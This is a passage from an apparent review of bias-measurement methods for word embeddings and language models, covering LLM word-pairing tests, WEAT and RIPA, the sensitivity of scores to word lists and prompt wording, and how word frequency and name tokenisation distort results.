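The pairing test is easy to adapt to new groups because it needs only labels and word lists. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) used "transgender" and "cisgender" as the labels (a cisgender person's gender matches the sex recorded at their birth). They listed common prejudices in consultation with transgender people and turned the list into eight categories of words, including appearance, honesty and risk. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish.

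Most scores were positive in both languages, meaning the models tended to pair "transgender" with the negative words. Yet the models answered no when asked directly whether it is appropriate to attribute good characteristics to cisgender people and bad ones to transgender people. The contrast is striking because the pairing prompt names both groups as openly as the direct question does.

Some of the words allow a different explanation. The negative words for risk include "harassment", "assault" and "suicide", and those for life outcomes include "homelessness" and "eviction". A model that writes "transgender" after "harassment" may have learned from texts about the harassment that transgender people suffer. The score would be the same if the model were portraying them as harassers, because a pairing leaves out how the word and the group are related. This explanation is weaker for appearance,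 where the negative words include "ugliness" and "repulsive", and where Hirsch and colleagues report one of the most consistent biases.

To compare bias across languages, Liang and Mahmoud's *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) translated Bai and colleagues' prompts and words into Arabic, Chinese, French and Spanish, and gave them to GPT-4. Age bias was strong in all five languages, with scores above 0.75 in each and close to 1 in Arabic. Race scores were above 0.4 in every language. The clearest difference was in French, which scored below 0.1 for both gender and religion.

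In Liang and Mahmoud's study, English scored high on the pairing test. Their abstract describes English as one of the less biased languages, but that applies to the question-answering benchmark they also used. Age similarly showed the lowest bias on the benchmark and the highest in the pairings. The study covers only one model. It also relied on machine translation, so a low score in French could mean that the translated words no longer carry the stereotype. Liang and Mahmoud, like Hirsch and colleagues, use the printed formula that divides by label, so a lopsided answer can score higher in their studies than in Apsel and Jones's.

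### Is it implicit bias?

Psychologists usually reserve "implicit" for associations that are automatic and hard to control. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply this meaning to language models. They describe implicit bias in people as unconscious and automatic, and treat a prompt that makes a model choose names as a counterpart of the IAT. The six models they tested showed mild stereotypes when rating statements about groups and strong ones when choosing names.

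*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) objects that this confuses how the researcher asks a question, which makes it direct or indirect, with how the answer comes about, which determines whether the attitude is implicit. The LLM Word Association Test is indirect because its prompts never ask for an opinion about the groups, but it collects an open choice and doesn't measure speed. A person could complete it by deliberately thinking about which words go with which groups. The study therefore suggests calling it an indirect measure.

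The pairings may also depend on how the model interprets the task. No name is the correct match for "wedding", so a reader trying to give a sensible answer may conclude that the conventional one is expected. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes a small test of this. After ChatGPT had paired a list of words with Sara and John, the researcher asked it whether it could be wrong, and its reply suggested that it had interpreted the prompt as a request for stereotypical answers. This is one conversation, and a model's account of its own answer may not be accurate. Still, having learned that people link weddings with women is different from treating Julia and Ben unequally, and the pairing score doesn't separate the two.

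The format may add to the apparent gap between models' explicit answers and their word pairings. The benchmark on which GPT-4 did so well let it answer that there was not enough information. The pairing prompt doesn't offer that option, and it discourages objections by telling the model not to add any other text.

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the difference in format could produce a gap of up to 0.5 between the name-choice score and the rating score, even for a model with no hidden bias. For the choice of names, a model receives five names from each group and fills the blanks in a sentence of the form "___ is good as ___ is bad". The answer counts as a stereotype if a white name goes with "good" and a Black name with "bad", so a model that picks one name from each group at random will score 0.5. For the ratings, the options run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and "neutral"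 counts as no stereotype. The same model could choose "neutral" every time and score 0.

Forced choices can also exaggerate a weak preference, because each new label depends on those already in the list. If the model happens to start with "marvelous – white" and "horrible – black", the simplest way to continue is to pair the other good words with "white" and the bad ones with "black". Sixteen matching labels are therefore not independent evidence of an association, and a score of 1 doesn't mean the association is as strong as possible.

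Bai and colleagues respond to the objection to the word "implicit". They replaced "Measuring Implicit Bias" in the title of their 2024 draft with "biased associations" in the journal version. They still use "implicit bias" in the text, but explain that it refers only to an indirect way of measuring associations and implies nothing about conscious or unconscious states in models or people. They also warn against comparing the scores with IAT results, because the IAT uses reaction times and their test uses openly stated pairings. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they make such a comparison, saying that people link "black" with negative words less confidently and less extremely than GPT-4 does.

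The objection about knowledge has less force under the weaker meaning, because the test is no longer meant to reveal a hidden attitude. Bai and colleagues don't regard a score of zero as the goal. A model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype in someone else's writing. They recommend the test as a first sign of where to look for unequal treatment, which their decision tasks measure directly.

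## How much does the score depend on the words and prompts chosen?

Every association test depends on a choice of words, and another reasonable choice can change the size of the score and sometimes its sign. A list of eight career words or women's names is a sample from a much larger set.

Suppose a tester scores each work-related word by its average cosine with men's names minus its average cosine with women's names. The (invented) scores are 0.06 for "salary", 0.05 for "business", 0.04 for "office", 0.01 for "professional", −0.01 for "colleague" and −0.08 for "secretary". Using only the first three words gives an average of 0.05, which links work with men, while using only the last three gives −0.03, which links it with women. The average for all six is 0.01.

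Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, suggest treating word lists as statistical samples. They applied Bolukbasi and colleagues' DirectBias to word vectors from several Reddit forums, then recalculated it many times with words redrawn at random from the original lists. The politics forum scored higher than the pictures forum, but the difference was small compared with the variation from redrawing (p > 0.5). The programming forum scored higher than the politics forum, and that difference was unlikely to come from the choice of words alone (p < 0.001). This check shows how much individual words matter, but it can't detect a fault that all the words share, because it only redraws words already on the list.

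### Doors and curtains

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) argues that a tester can get almost any result from WEAT by choosing the attribute words. In one of its examples, "door" is more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". Both results have the largest possible effect size.

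The size follows from the formula. With one target word in each group, nothing varies within a group, so the effect size is always at one of its limits. For two words with associations $s_1$ and $s_2$, it is

$$d=\frac{s_1-s_2}{|s_1-s_2|/2}=\pm 2$$

These invented cosines produce roughly the same gaps as the real vectors:

| | "masculine" | "feminine" | Difference | "man" | "woman" | Difference |
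|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| curtain | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

With the first pair of attributes, the gap between "door" and "curtain" is 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the effect size is 2. With the second pair, the gap is −0.07, the standard deviation is 0.035 and the effect size is −2. A gap of 0.0002 would also give an effect size of 2, because the standard deviation would again be half the gap.

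The proof explains the size but not the change of sign. For that, it helps to rewrite the top line of WEAT's effect size. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the difference between the two groups' mean associations equals

$$(\bar{x}-\bar{y})\cdot(\bar{a}-\bar{b})$$

where $\bar{x}$, $\bar{y}$, $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the average vectors of the four lists. WEAT therefore compares two arrows, one running between the target groups and one between the attributes. The score is positive if they point broadly the same way and negative if they point in opposite directions. "Door" and "curtain" have little to do with gender, so their arrow is almost at right angles to any gender arrow, and a slightly different gender arrow can reverse the sign. For flowers and insects, the two arrows are much better aligned, and changing a few words is unlikely to reverse the result.

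Ethayarajh and colleagues call the contrived results highly significant and report p-values of zero. But two target words can be split in only two ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.5 if ties count, as they usually do. Real tests also use longer lists, in which one odd word has less influence. The example is a good reason to distrust results for words with weak associations, but it doesn't show that an honest choice of words could reverse WEAT's strongest findings.

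### RIPA

Ethayarajh and colleagues also object to cosine similarity because it divides by the lengths of the vectors, which depend partly on how common the words are. Suppose the vector for "table" has length 3, and its dot product (multiply the matching entries, then add the results) is 6 with both "he" and "she". In an idealised model, equal dot products mean that the training text links "table" equally to both words. But if "he" has length 4 and "she" has length 5, the cosines are 6/12 = 0.50 and 6/15 = 0.40, so "table" appears more closely associated with "he".

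They conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but it can also underestimate it. If the dot product of "table" with "she" were 7.5, "table" would lean female in the text, but both cosines would be 0.50 and would not show the lean.

Their alternative is the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a word $w$ and a single pair of gender words, $x$ and $y$, it is

$$\text{RIPA}(w)=w\cdot\frac{x-y}{\lVert x-y\rVert}$$

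With several pairs, RIPA replaces the fraction with the main direction their differences share, much like Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender direction. It doesn't divide by the lengths of $w$, $x$ and $y$, so "table" scores zero when the dot products are equal. In the idealised model, RIPA is also proportional to $\log[P(w\mid x)/P(w\mid y)]$, a log ratio like the one Bordia and Bowman calculate from word counts.

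This allows a comparison between vectors and the text they came from. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained word2vec on Wikipedia and measured the average size of the gender association in both. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, it was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors. For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors. "Nurse" went from −0.19 to −1.05, where negative numbers mean female. Word2vec therefore amplified stereotypes without making most words more gendered.

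RIPA has no p-value. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that whether an association is due to chance depends on how often the words appeared together in the training text, and the vectors alone don't contain that information.

### Changing the gender pair

According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, RIPA should barely change if a tester defines gender with "king" and "queen" instead of "man" and "woman". Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) tested this in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, using 320 professions and the Google News vectors. The change reversed the direction of the measured bias for 91 professions, or 28%.

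They then compared ten common gender pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", on three measures: WEAT's word association with a single attribute word on each side, RIPA, and a count of how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours leaned male or female. In the table, agreement is 1 if all ten pairs agree on which side each profession falls, and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. The last column gives the share of switches between pairs that moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation, with the standard deviation calculated over about 48,000 common words.

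| Measure | Agreement on direction | Large changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT's word association | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.29 | 71% |

With RIPA, "surgeon" scored as male when the word pair was "she" and "he", but as female when it was "woman" and "man". With WEAT's association and the pair "she" and "he", "surgeon" scored as male but the plural "surgeons" as female. The choice of pair made more difference than the choice between these two formulas, whose average agreement was 0.83 when they used the same pair.

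Disagreement about professions could mean the professions have no clear gender. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested 26 animal names with a known sex, such as "hen" and "rooster". Agreement between WEAT's association and the correct answers was 0.54 for "she" and "he", but only 0.08 for the seemingly most obvious pair, "female" and "male".

These tests are harsher than an ordinary WEAT, which averages over several attribute words. In the agreement figure, a move from barely male to barely female also counts as a complete reversal. But the large changes in score show that the problem isn't confined to words with scores near zero.

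Du, Fang and Nguyen (*Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, 2021) give a more favourable picture of some parts of the method. They trained 32 sets of vectors for each combination of three text collections and two programs, changing only the random numbers that start the training. With 23 gender pairs, most words had a reliability above 0.6 across the 32 sets, which they consider acceptable. Very unreliable words made up only 0.1% of the full vocabulary, though this was about ten times their share among 10,000 frequent words.

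They also checked six of WEAT's own lists, including those for maths, science, career and family. The scores of the eight words in each list mostly rose and fell together when the gender pair changed. This is good evidence that the lists aren't random collections.

The three formulas that Zhang and colleagues compared did worse, and Du and colleagues report that they generally fail to agree. Yet scores from different formulas correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. The two results are compatible because the formulas can agree on which words lean male while disagreeing on which gender pairs make a particular word look most male.

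### Where published lists come from

A word list can give consistent scores and still represent the wrong concept. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers drew words from a body of text, seven reused lists from earlier bias research, six borrowed from the social sciences, and five used lists the researchers chose by hand (some papers used more than one method). A few used dictionaries, crowd workers or population data. Many papers didn't explain why they used particular words, and Antoniak and Mimno couldn't find the full list for one paper.

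Some word lists already include the association they are meant to test. One for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so a link between domestic work and women is partly circular. One for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", which builds in prejudices about weight and age. A list of unpleasant words includes "poverty", "jail" and "cancer", which might appear more often near one group because a text reports on that group's circumstances. Two lists of surnames, one Black and one white, both include "Harris" and "Robinson".

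Antoniak and Mimno trained word vectors on book reviews and measured how close six published lists of "female" words were to unpleasant words. One list had general terms such as "woman" and "she", another had "nun", "heroine" and "actress", and a third had occupations such as "nanny". The lists gave similar results for reviews of romances but very different ones for reviews of history and biography. A researcher comparing how negatively the reviews portray women could therefore find a large difference with one list and none with another.

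The original code wasn't available, so van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiments from the description. They reproduced most of the results, including the wide variation between "female" lists. Antoniak and Mimno had reported that a clear direction between two lists is harder to find when their words are similar. Van der Togt and colleagues confirmed this for Wikipedia and newspaper articles, but saw little or no such pattern in the book reviews.

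### Names, double meanings and translations

Names are convenient stand-ins for groups, but parents' choice of name depends on their income, education and generation as well as their race. Published lists of African American names include Lakisha, Tanisha and Latoya, which were most popular in the 1970s and 1980s. If the names on the other list belong to a different generation or social class, the test can't separate race from age or class. WEAT itself uses names to signal age in its test of young and old people. Antoniak and Mimno also cite a 2019 study by Sedoc and Ungar, in which names and pronouns produced different directions in a model's vectors, and a direction meant to capture gender could capture age.

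Many words also have a second meaning that can make an answer look biased when it isn't. In Bai and colleagues' weapons test, for example, a model assigns "black" or "white" to weapons and harmless objects. Rifles and revolvers often are black and ice cream is often white, and GPT-4 labels them that way in the answer they print. Colour can't explain the whole answer, since GPT-4 also labels the camera and the Walkman "white", but the score doesn't separate colour from race.

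Translating a word list can add new associations and lose old ones. In French, "carrière" (career) is feminine and "mariage" (marriage) is masculine, so the articles and adjectives around them could pull their vectors in the opposite direction from the stereotype. Stereotypes may also vary by culture, and Stańczak (*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, 2023) argues that gender bias does, so researchers need to look beyond English. A translated American list can show whether an American stereotype exists in another language, but it may miss local ones.

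### Rewording a prompt

Researchers must also choose how to word the prompt. Bai and colleagues use three instructions in their test, telling the model to "pick a word", "assign one of" the two labels, or "choose between" them. GPT-4 generated the synonyms in their fourth version.

| Model and test | "Pick" | "Assign" | "Choose" | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, gender and career | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
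| GPT-4, gender and power | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3 Opus, gender and career | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 70B, gender and career | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2 70B, race and guilt | 0.02 | 0.04 | refused | 0.89 |
| All models and tests | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Changing the wording hardly affects the overall average, but it can completely change individual results. Llama 2 70B shows almost no link between gender and careers when told to "pick", and a strong one when told to "choose". A paper that used only one of these instructions could have reported either result, depending on which it used.

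Replacing the test words with synonyms lowered GPT-4's career score but raised its power score. The new family words included "nuptials", "kinfolk" and "residence", which are more formal than "wedding", "family" and "home", and "residence" suggests domestic life less strongly than "home". GPT-4's stereotype may depend on particular words, or the synonyms may be a poorer sample of the concept, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

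Changing the words for the groups affected the score more than changing the instruction did. Across all four versions of the instruction, average scores were 0.70 to 0.82 with the labels "black" and "white" and −0.11 to −0.01 with surnames.

An average near zero can also hide a change in behaviour. GPT-4 scored about zero on these surnames with both "pick" and "assign". With "pick", the 95% interval was 0.001 wide, so practically every run must have produced the same score, as would happen if GPT-4 split the words evenly each time. With "assign", the interval ran from −0.31 to 0.22. For an interval that wide with 50 runs per test, most scores must have been close to 1 or −1, so GPT-4 must have given nearly all the good words to one surname in most runs, favouring the Black and the white surname about equally often.

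One possible cause is the order of the options. A model that always assigns the good words to the first name will score 1 when the white name comes first and −1 when the Black name does. If a tester keeps the order fixed, this pattern looks like extreme racial bias. Bai and colleagues shuffled the labels, so the order effect would cancel out in their averages and appear only as a wide spread in the scores. GPT-4 may instead have preferred certain surnames for reasons unrelated to race, and the averages can't show which explanation is right.

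All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so current models may be more or less sensitive to wording. The figures still show that testers should use more than one wording and publish the spread of scores as well as the average.

### Do borrowed lists solve the problem?

One defence of WEAT is that its lists come from IATs, whose words were chosen years earlier. This prevents a tester from trying words until the desired result appears, and it rules out contrived examples like "door" and "curtain". Du and colleagues' results also suggest that the words on WEAT's gender lists belong together.

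A word works in an IAT if participants recognise it and sort it easily, but it may still be rare in a body of text or appear there mostly in another sense. Antoniak and Mimno argue that a borrowed list still needs to be checked against the text under study. WEAT's permutation test can't replace that check, because it only reshuffles the words already on the lists.

Testers also have to adapt the material they borrow. Bai and colleagues started from an IAT on racial attitudes that used photographs of Black and white faces, and they replaced the photographs with the words "black" and "white". This introduced an ambiguity, because the words can also refer to colours.

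*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* observes that no standard exists for the evidence needed to trust a bias measure. Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers publish their word lists, explain each choice and compare the results with those from alternative lists. The comparison is especially informative when the second list represents the group differently, as the surnames did in Bai and colleagues' study.

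## How does word frequency distort the score?

A word's vector reflects its frequency as well as its meaning. If one list's words are more common than the other's, that difference alone can produce a nonzero WEAT score, even when both lists represent their groups equally well.

### How frequency gets into a vector

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) trained vectors on the English Wikipedia with word2vec, GloVe and FastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses parts of words. They sorted the vocabulary into frequency bands and averaged the cosine similarity of 500 random word pairs for each combination of bands. With all three programs, pairs of very common words were the most similar. With GloVe, words in the same band were fairly similar even when both were rare, while common words had little similarity to rare ones.

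Common words might really be closer in meaning, so the researchers shuffled all the words of Wikipedia and trained new vectors on the result. Similarity still depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of program and settings they tried.

Their explanation starts from a word's neighbours in the training text. In shuffled text, a word that appears a million times has nearly the same mix of neighbours as any other word that common, so the two vectors end up close together. A word that appears 100 times has a small random sample of neighbours, so its vector depends more on chance. Rare words therefore end up scattered in word2vec, and the idea that rare words resemble each other fits GloVe better than word2vec.

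### From frequency to a WEAT score

Suppose a tester compares eight common names with eight rare ones, using pleasant words that are common and unpleasant words that are rare. No two of the words are related in meaning. Each word's vector has a 3 in a position where every other word has a 0. All the vectors also share one position for frequency, which holds 1 for common words and −1 for rare ones. Every vector then has a squared length of 10, and the cosine between two different words is 1/10 if they are both common or both rare, and −1/10 otherwise.

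| | Pleasant (common) | Unpleasant (rare) | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common names | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Rare names | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

The groups' associations differ by 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.20, so the effect size is 2, the maximum. The p-value is 1 in 12,870, because no other split of the names produces as large a difference. The permutation test doesn't reveal the distortion, because the two groups of names do differ, though only in frequency.

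The distortion occurs only when the two groups of names differ in frequency and the pleasant and unpleasant words do too. If the pleasant and unpleasant words were equally common, every name's association would be zero, and if the names were equally common, they would all have the same association. If only the common words resembled each other, the associations would be 0.10 and 0, and the effect size would still be 2. Real vectors also contain meaning and noise, which would usually make the effect less extreme.

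### Bias in shuffled text

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) used shuffled text to test how much word frequency affects gender scores. They made five shuffled versions of a Wikipedia text of about 1.7 billion tokens, trained word2vec and GloVe vectors on each, and averaged the five scores for every word that appeared at least 100 times. The score was WEAT's word association, calculated with eight female and eight male terms.

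Shuffling removes every real association, so no group of words should lean male or female on average. But with both GloVe and word2vec, words leaned more male the more common they were. Above roughly 10,000 occurrences, the average score in a frequency band was large compared with the spread of scores within it. Only about 5% of the vocabulary is that common, but it includes many of the everyday words testers use. Rare words leaned female with GloVe and slightly male with word2vec.

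The same trend appeared in ready-made vectors trained on ordinary text. In GloVe, roughly the 3,000 most common words leaned male and rarer words leaned female. In word2vec, the shift towards male was concentrated in the 100 most common words.

Common words lie closer to the male list, probably because male terms are also more common. In the Wikipedia text, "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, while "his" appears 9.6 million times and "hers" only 5,706. WEAT gives each word in a list equal weight, so "hers" counts as much as "she".

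Tests on shuffled text show that frequency distorts the score, but not how much of an ordinary score that distortion accounts for. Frequency is the only pattern left in shuffled text, whereas in ordinary text meaning also affects the score.

### Making "he" rarer

In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, Valentini and colleagues kept Wikipedia's word order but randomly removed sentences containing "he", making versions in which the word appeared a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times. They scored more than 4,000 words in each version by their closeness to "she" minus their closeness to "he". The remaining sentences still used "he" in the same ways, so a good measure should have given about the same results each time.

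GloVe's results changed the most as "he" became rarer. Common words moved towards "she" and rare words towards "he". When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", while "lioness" tended to score as male. In word2vec, only very common words shifted much. In FastText, words of every frequency moved towards "she" until they all scored as female.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they compared "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor". These tests used a single word on each side, which makes the cause clear but probably makes the scores less stable than with longer lists. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing lists with similar average frequencies or, when training new vectors, duplicating random documents until the frequencies on the two sides balance.

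### Apparent racial bias across American cities

Frequency can also make WEAT appear to predict people's attitudes. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) studied 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on a sample from all the areas, then continued training it on 500,000 tweets from one area at a time. For each area, they ran WEAT with Black and white names and pleasant and unpleasant words, and compared the score with five measures of racial attitudes or segregation.

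The table gives the strength of each relationship before and after controlling for other variables. The standard controls include poverty, education and population density. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Controls | Average IAT score | Stated preference for white people | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
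| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black share of name mentions | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Three of the five relationships in the first row run in the wrong direction, which should already raise doubts. For example, areas with more racial resentment had less anti-Black bias according to WEAT.

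Van Loon and colleagues explain the results through name frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, so rare names tend to be closer to negative words. Twitter users mention Black names less often where few Black people live, and WEAT scores show more bias there. The attitude measures also vary with the Black share of the population, which creates a correlation between them and the WEAT scores.

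The Twitter study concludes that name frequency explains all five relationships. This is convincing for the IAT, where controlling for name frequency reduces the figure from 0.23 to 0.06. For segregation, the figure only shrinks from −0.19 to −0.12, the same as with the standard controls. Name frequency also closely follows the size of the Black population, so controlling for it could remove a real difference in how people in these areas write. The shuffled-text experiment is stronger evidence that the distortion exists, while the Twitter study shows how it could mislead a researcher who used WEAT to compare places.

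### Rare names in language models

Language models add another complication, because they often split rare names into several tokens. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied 3,757 American first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They counted the names in the models' training texts, or in reconstructions of them. In Wikipedia, the median white man's name appeared 28,455 times and the median Black woman's name 1,566 times. BERT had a single token for 62% of white men's names and 8% of Black women's names. (GPT-2 was different. The study says that white men's names were the most likely to be single tokens in every model, but its table gives 53.5% for them and 54.1% for Black women's names.)

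Wolfe and Caliskan tested how much a name's vector changes with its context by taking 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "Taylor" and substituting each of the other names in turn. The vectors of rare names changed less from sentence to sentence. The correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its vectors across sentences ranged from −0.52 to −0.76, depending on the model and layer.

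The original paper (2021.emnlp-main.41) concluded that the models had overfitted rare names, tying them too closely to the few contexts in which they had appeared. It based this partly on a comparison between each name's vector and its starting vector in the model. *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reports a programming error in that comparison, and the result disappeared after correction. The finding that rare names respond less to context still holds, but the evidence for overfitting is much weaker.

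Wolfe and Caliskan also correlated name frequency with WEAT-style scores. In the first two rows, which cover non-white names, a positive number means more common names scored as more pleasant. In the last row, a negative number means more common women's names leaned more towards family than career.

| Association | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness, 25 words per list | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
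| Pleasantness, 8 words per list | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Career over family | −0.55 | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.33 |

BERT's strong racial result disappears with the shorter lists. GPT-2, the only one of the four models built purely to generate text, shows almost no effect in any row. BERT's gender result also goes against the idea that rarer names have more stereotyped scores. A frequency effect found in one set of vectors may therefore be absent or reversed in another.

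### The names missing from the first WEAT study

Word frequency matters for interpreting the first WEAT study because Caliskan-Islam and colleagues deleted rare African American names from it. They then removed the same number of European American names at random, which kept the lists equally long but didn't match the names' frequencies. They also dropped rare names from the hiring-study lists.

If rare names tend to end up closer to unpleasant words, dropping the rarest African American names probably lowered the bias score, but any remaining frequency gap could still have raised it. The score for the IAT names was much higher with GloVe than with word2vec. That could be because frequency distorts GloVe's scores more, but the two programs were also trained on different texts. A better test would pair each African American name with a European American name of similar frequency.

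### Counting associations directly

Another remedy is to avoid vectors and count which words appear together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words appear near each other with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, measure bias by taking a word's PMI with one group's words, A, and subtracting its PMI with the other's, B:

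$$\text{Bias}(x)=\text{PMI}(x,A)-\text{PMI}(x,B)=\log\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}$$

The word's own frequency, P(x), cancels out. This leaves the log of a ratio of two rates, much like the per-mention score for generated text, so "he" being more common than "she" doesn't matter.

Suppose a text has 100,000 words near female terms, of which 80 are "nurse", and 300,000 near male terms, of which 60 are "nurse". The rates are 0.08% and 0.02%, so "nurse" is four times as likely near female terms, and the score is log 4 = 1.39. When the word makes up only a small share of the nearby words, as here, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

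$$\text{Bias}(x)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{f_A}+\frac{1}{f_B}}$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two counts. With 80 and 60, the interval runs from 1.05 to 1.72, so the true ratio is probably between 2.9 and 5.6. The real figure for "nurse" in the Wikipedia text used by Valentini and colleagues was 1.32, or 3.7 times.

The interval also shows that the score is unreliable for rare words. If "nurse" appeared only four times near female terms and three times near male terms, the score would still be 1.39, but the interval would run from −0.11 to 2.88. The word could be 18 times as likely near female terms, or slightly more likely near male ones. If one count is zero, the score is infinite unless the tester replaces the zero with a small number, and that number then largely determines the result. With counts of four and zero, replacing the zero with 0.01 would give a ratio of 1,200.

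Even for common words, the interval is probably too narrow because it treats each appearance as independent evidence. A single article about one nurse may use the word "nurse" twenty times.

In the shuffled-text experiment, the PMI score had no clear relationship with frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout. It also matched real statistics about as well as word vectors did. Its correlation with the share of women in each occupation was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for both word2vec and GloVe trained on the same text.

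Like other direct counts, PMI misses indirect associations unless the tester adds enough related words to the lists. As a compromise, *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) proposes estimating direct associations from a trained word2vec model, which smooths out some of the noise in the counts. PMI is computed from text, so it can describe a generative model's training data or output but not its internal vectors.

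### What is known about current generative models

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) finds that word frequency is still detectable in the input vectors of newer models, Pythia and SmolLM2, and cites earlier evidence that common tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones. Length alone wouldn't affect WEAT, because cosine similarity ignores it. Direction does affect WEAT, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) cites evidence that the main directions shared by older word vectors reflect frequency rather than meaning. Whitening, which Ono and colleagues used to correct for the narrow cone, might therefore also reduce frequency effects.

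Measures based on probabilities have a similar problem. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that one component of BERT and GPT-2 raises the probability of common words and lowers that of rare ones. This can distort a comparison of how likely the model is to write "Julia" or "Ben", because one name may be more common. Comparing the probability of "wedding" after each name largely avoids the problem, because the same word is scored both times.

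Evidence on how current models treat names is mixed. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked small open chat models which of two names best fits a sentence, such as one about someone filling out tax forms. All five models in their main analysis tended to choose the name that was more popular among American babies, though the effect was close to zero for Llama. The order of the names mattered far more. The models were 2.5 to 22 times as likely to choose the first name as the second. The number of tokens in a name made no apparent difference.

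A name's popularity among babies and its frequency in training text are different measures. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) compared how often models chose each of 352 Chinese names with how often the names appeared in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. It found no significant relationship for most models.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, looked at how models split names into tokens. "Emily" may be a single token, while "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee". They checked nearly 500,000 first names from Florida voter records against the vocabularies of 12 language models, and only 4,052 were a single token in all of them. Among the more common names, those associated with Black people had 0.42 times the odds of those associated with white people of being a single token in at least one vocabulary, after adjustment for length and frequency among voters.

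They then matched single-token names with names split into several tokens, keeping racial and gender group the same and length and frequency similar. They put the names into prompts about hiring, fellowships, loans and medical assessments, and read the probabilities of relevant adjectives from a middle layer of each model. In Qwen3-4B, "competent" and similar words were more probable for single-token names, and the other three settings showed similar gaps. The gaps were much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B and inconsistent in Ministral-3-3B. At the output stage, the average gaps for hiring and medical assessment reversed, so a gap inside a model doesn't show which name its answer will favour.

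This makes tokenisation a plausible source of error in any test that compares names, but it doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. Nayeem and Rafiei could match names on how common they are among voters, but not on how often each model had seen them in training. A name may get a single token because it is common in the training text, so models have usually seen single-token names more often.

To separate them, researchers would need to change how often a name appears in a generative model's training text, retrain the model and repeat the association test, as Valentini and colleagues did for Wikipedia vectors. Without retraining, a tester can still match names on number of tokens and on frequency in a large public text, then check whether the score changes.

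## What do the effect size and the p-value mean?

WEAT's effect size measures how consistently two groups of words differ. Its p-value measures how often a random regrouping of the same words would produce a difference as large. Neither number gives the size of the difference or shows whether another body of text or another training run would give the same result.

### Dividing every association by ten

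In the earlier four-word example, the associations with pleasantness were 0.30 for "rose", 0.20 for "tulip", −0.10 for "wasp" and 0.00 for "bee". The table shows what happens if all four shrink to a tenth of their size, or if "rose" alone rises to 0.90.

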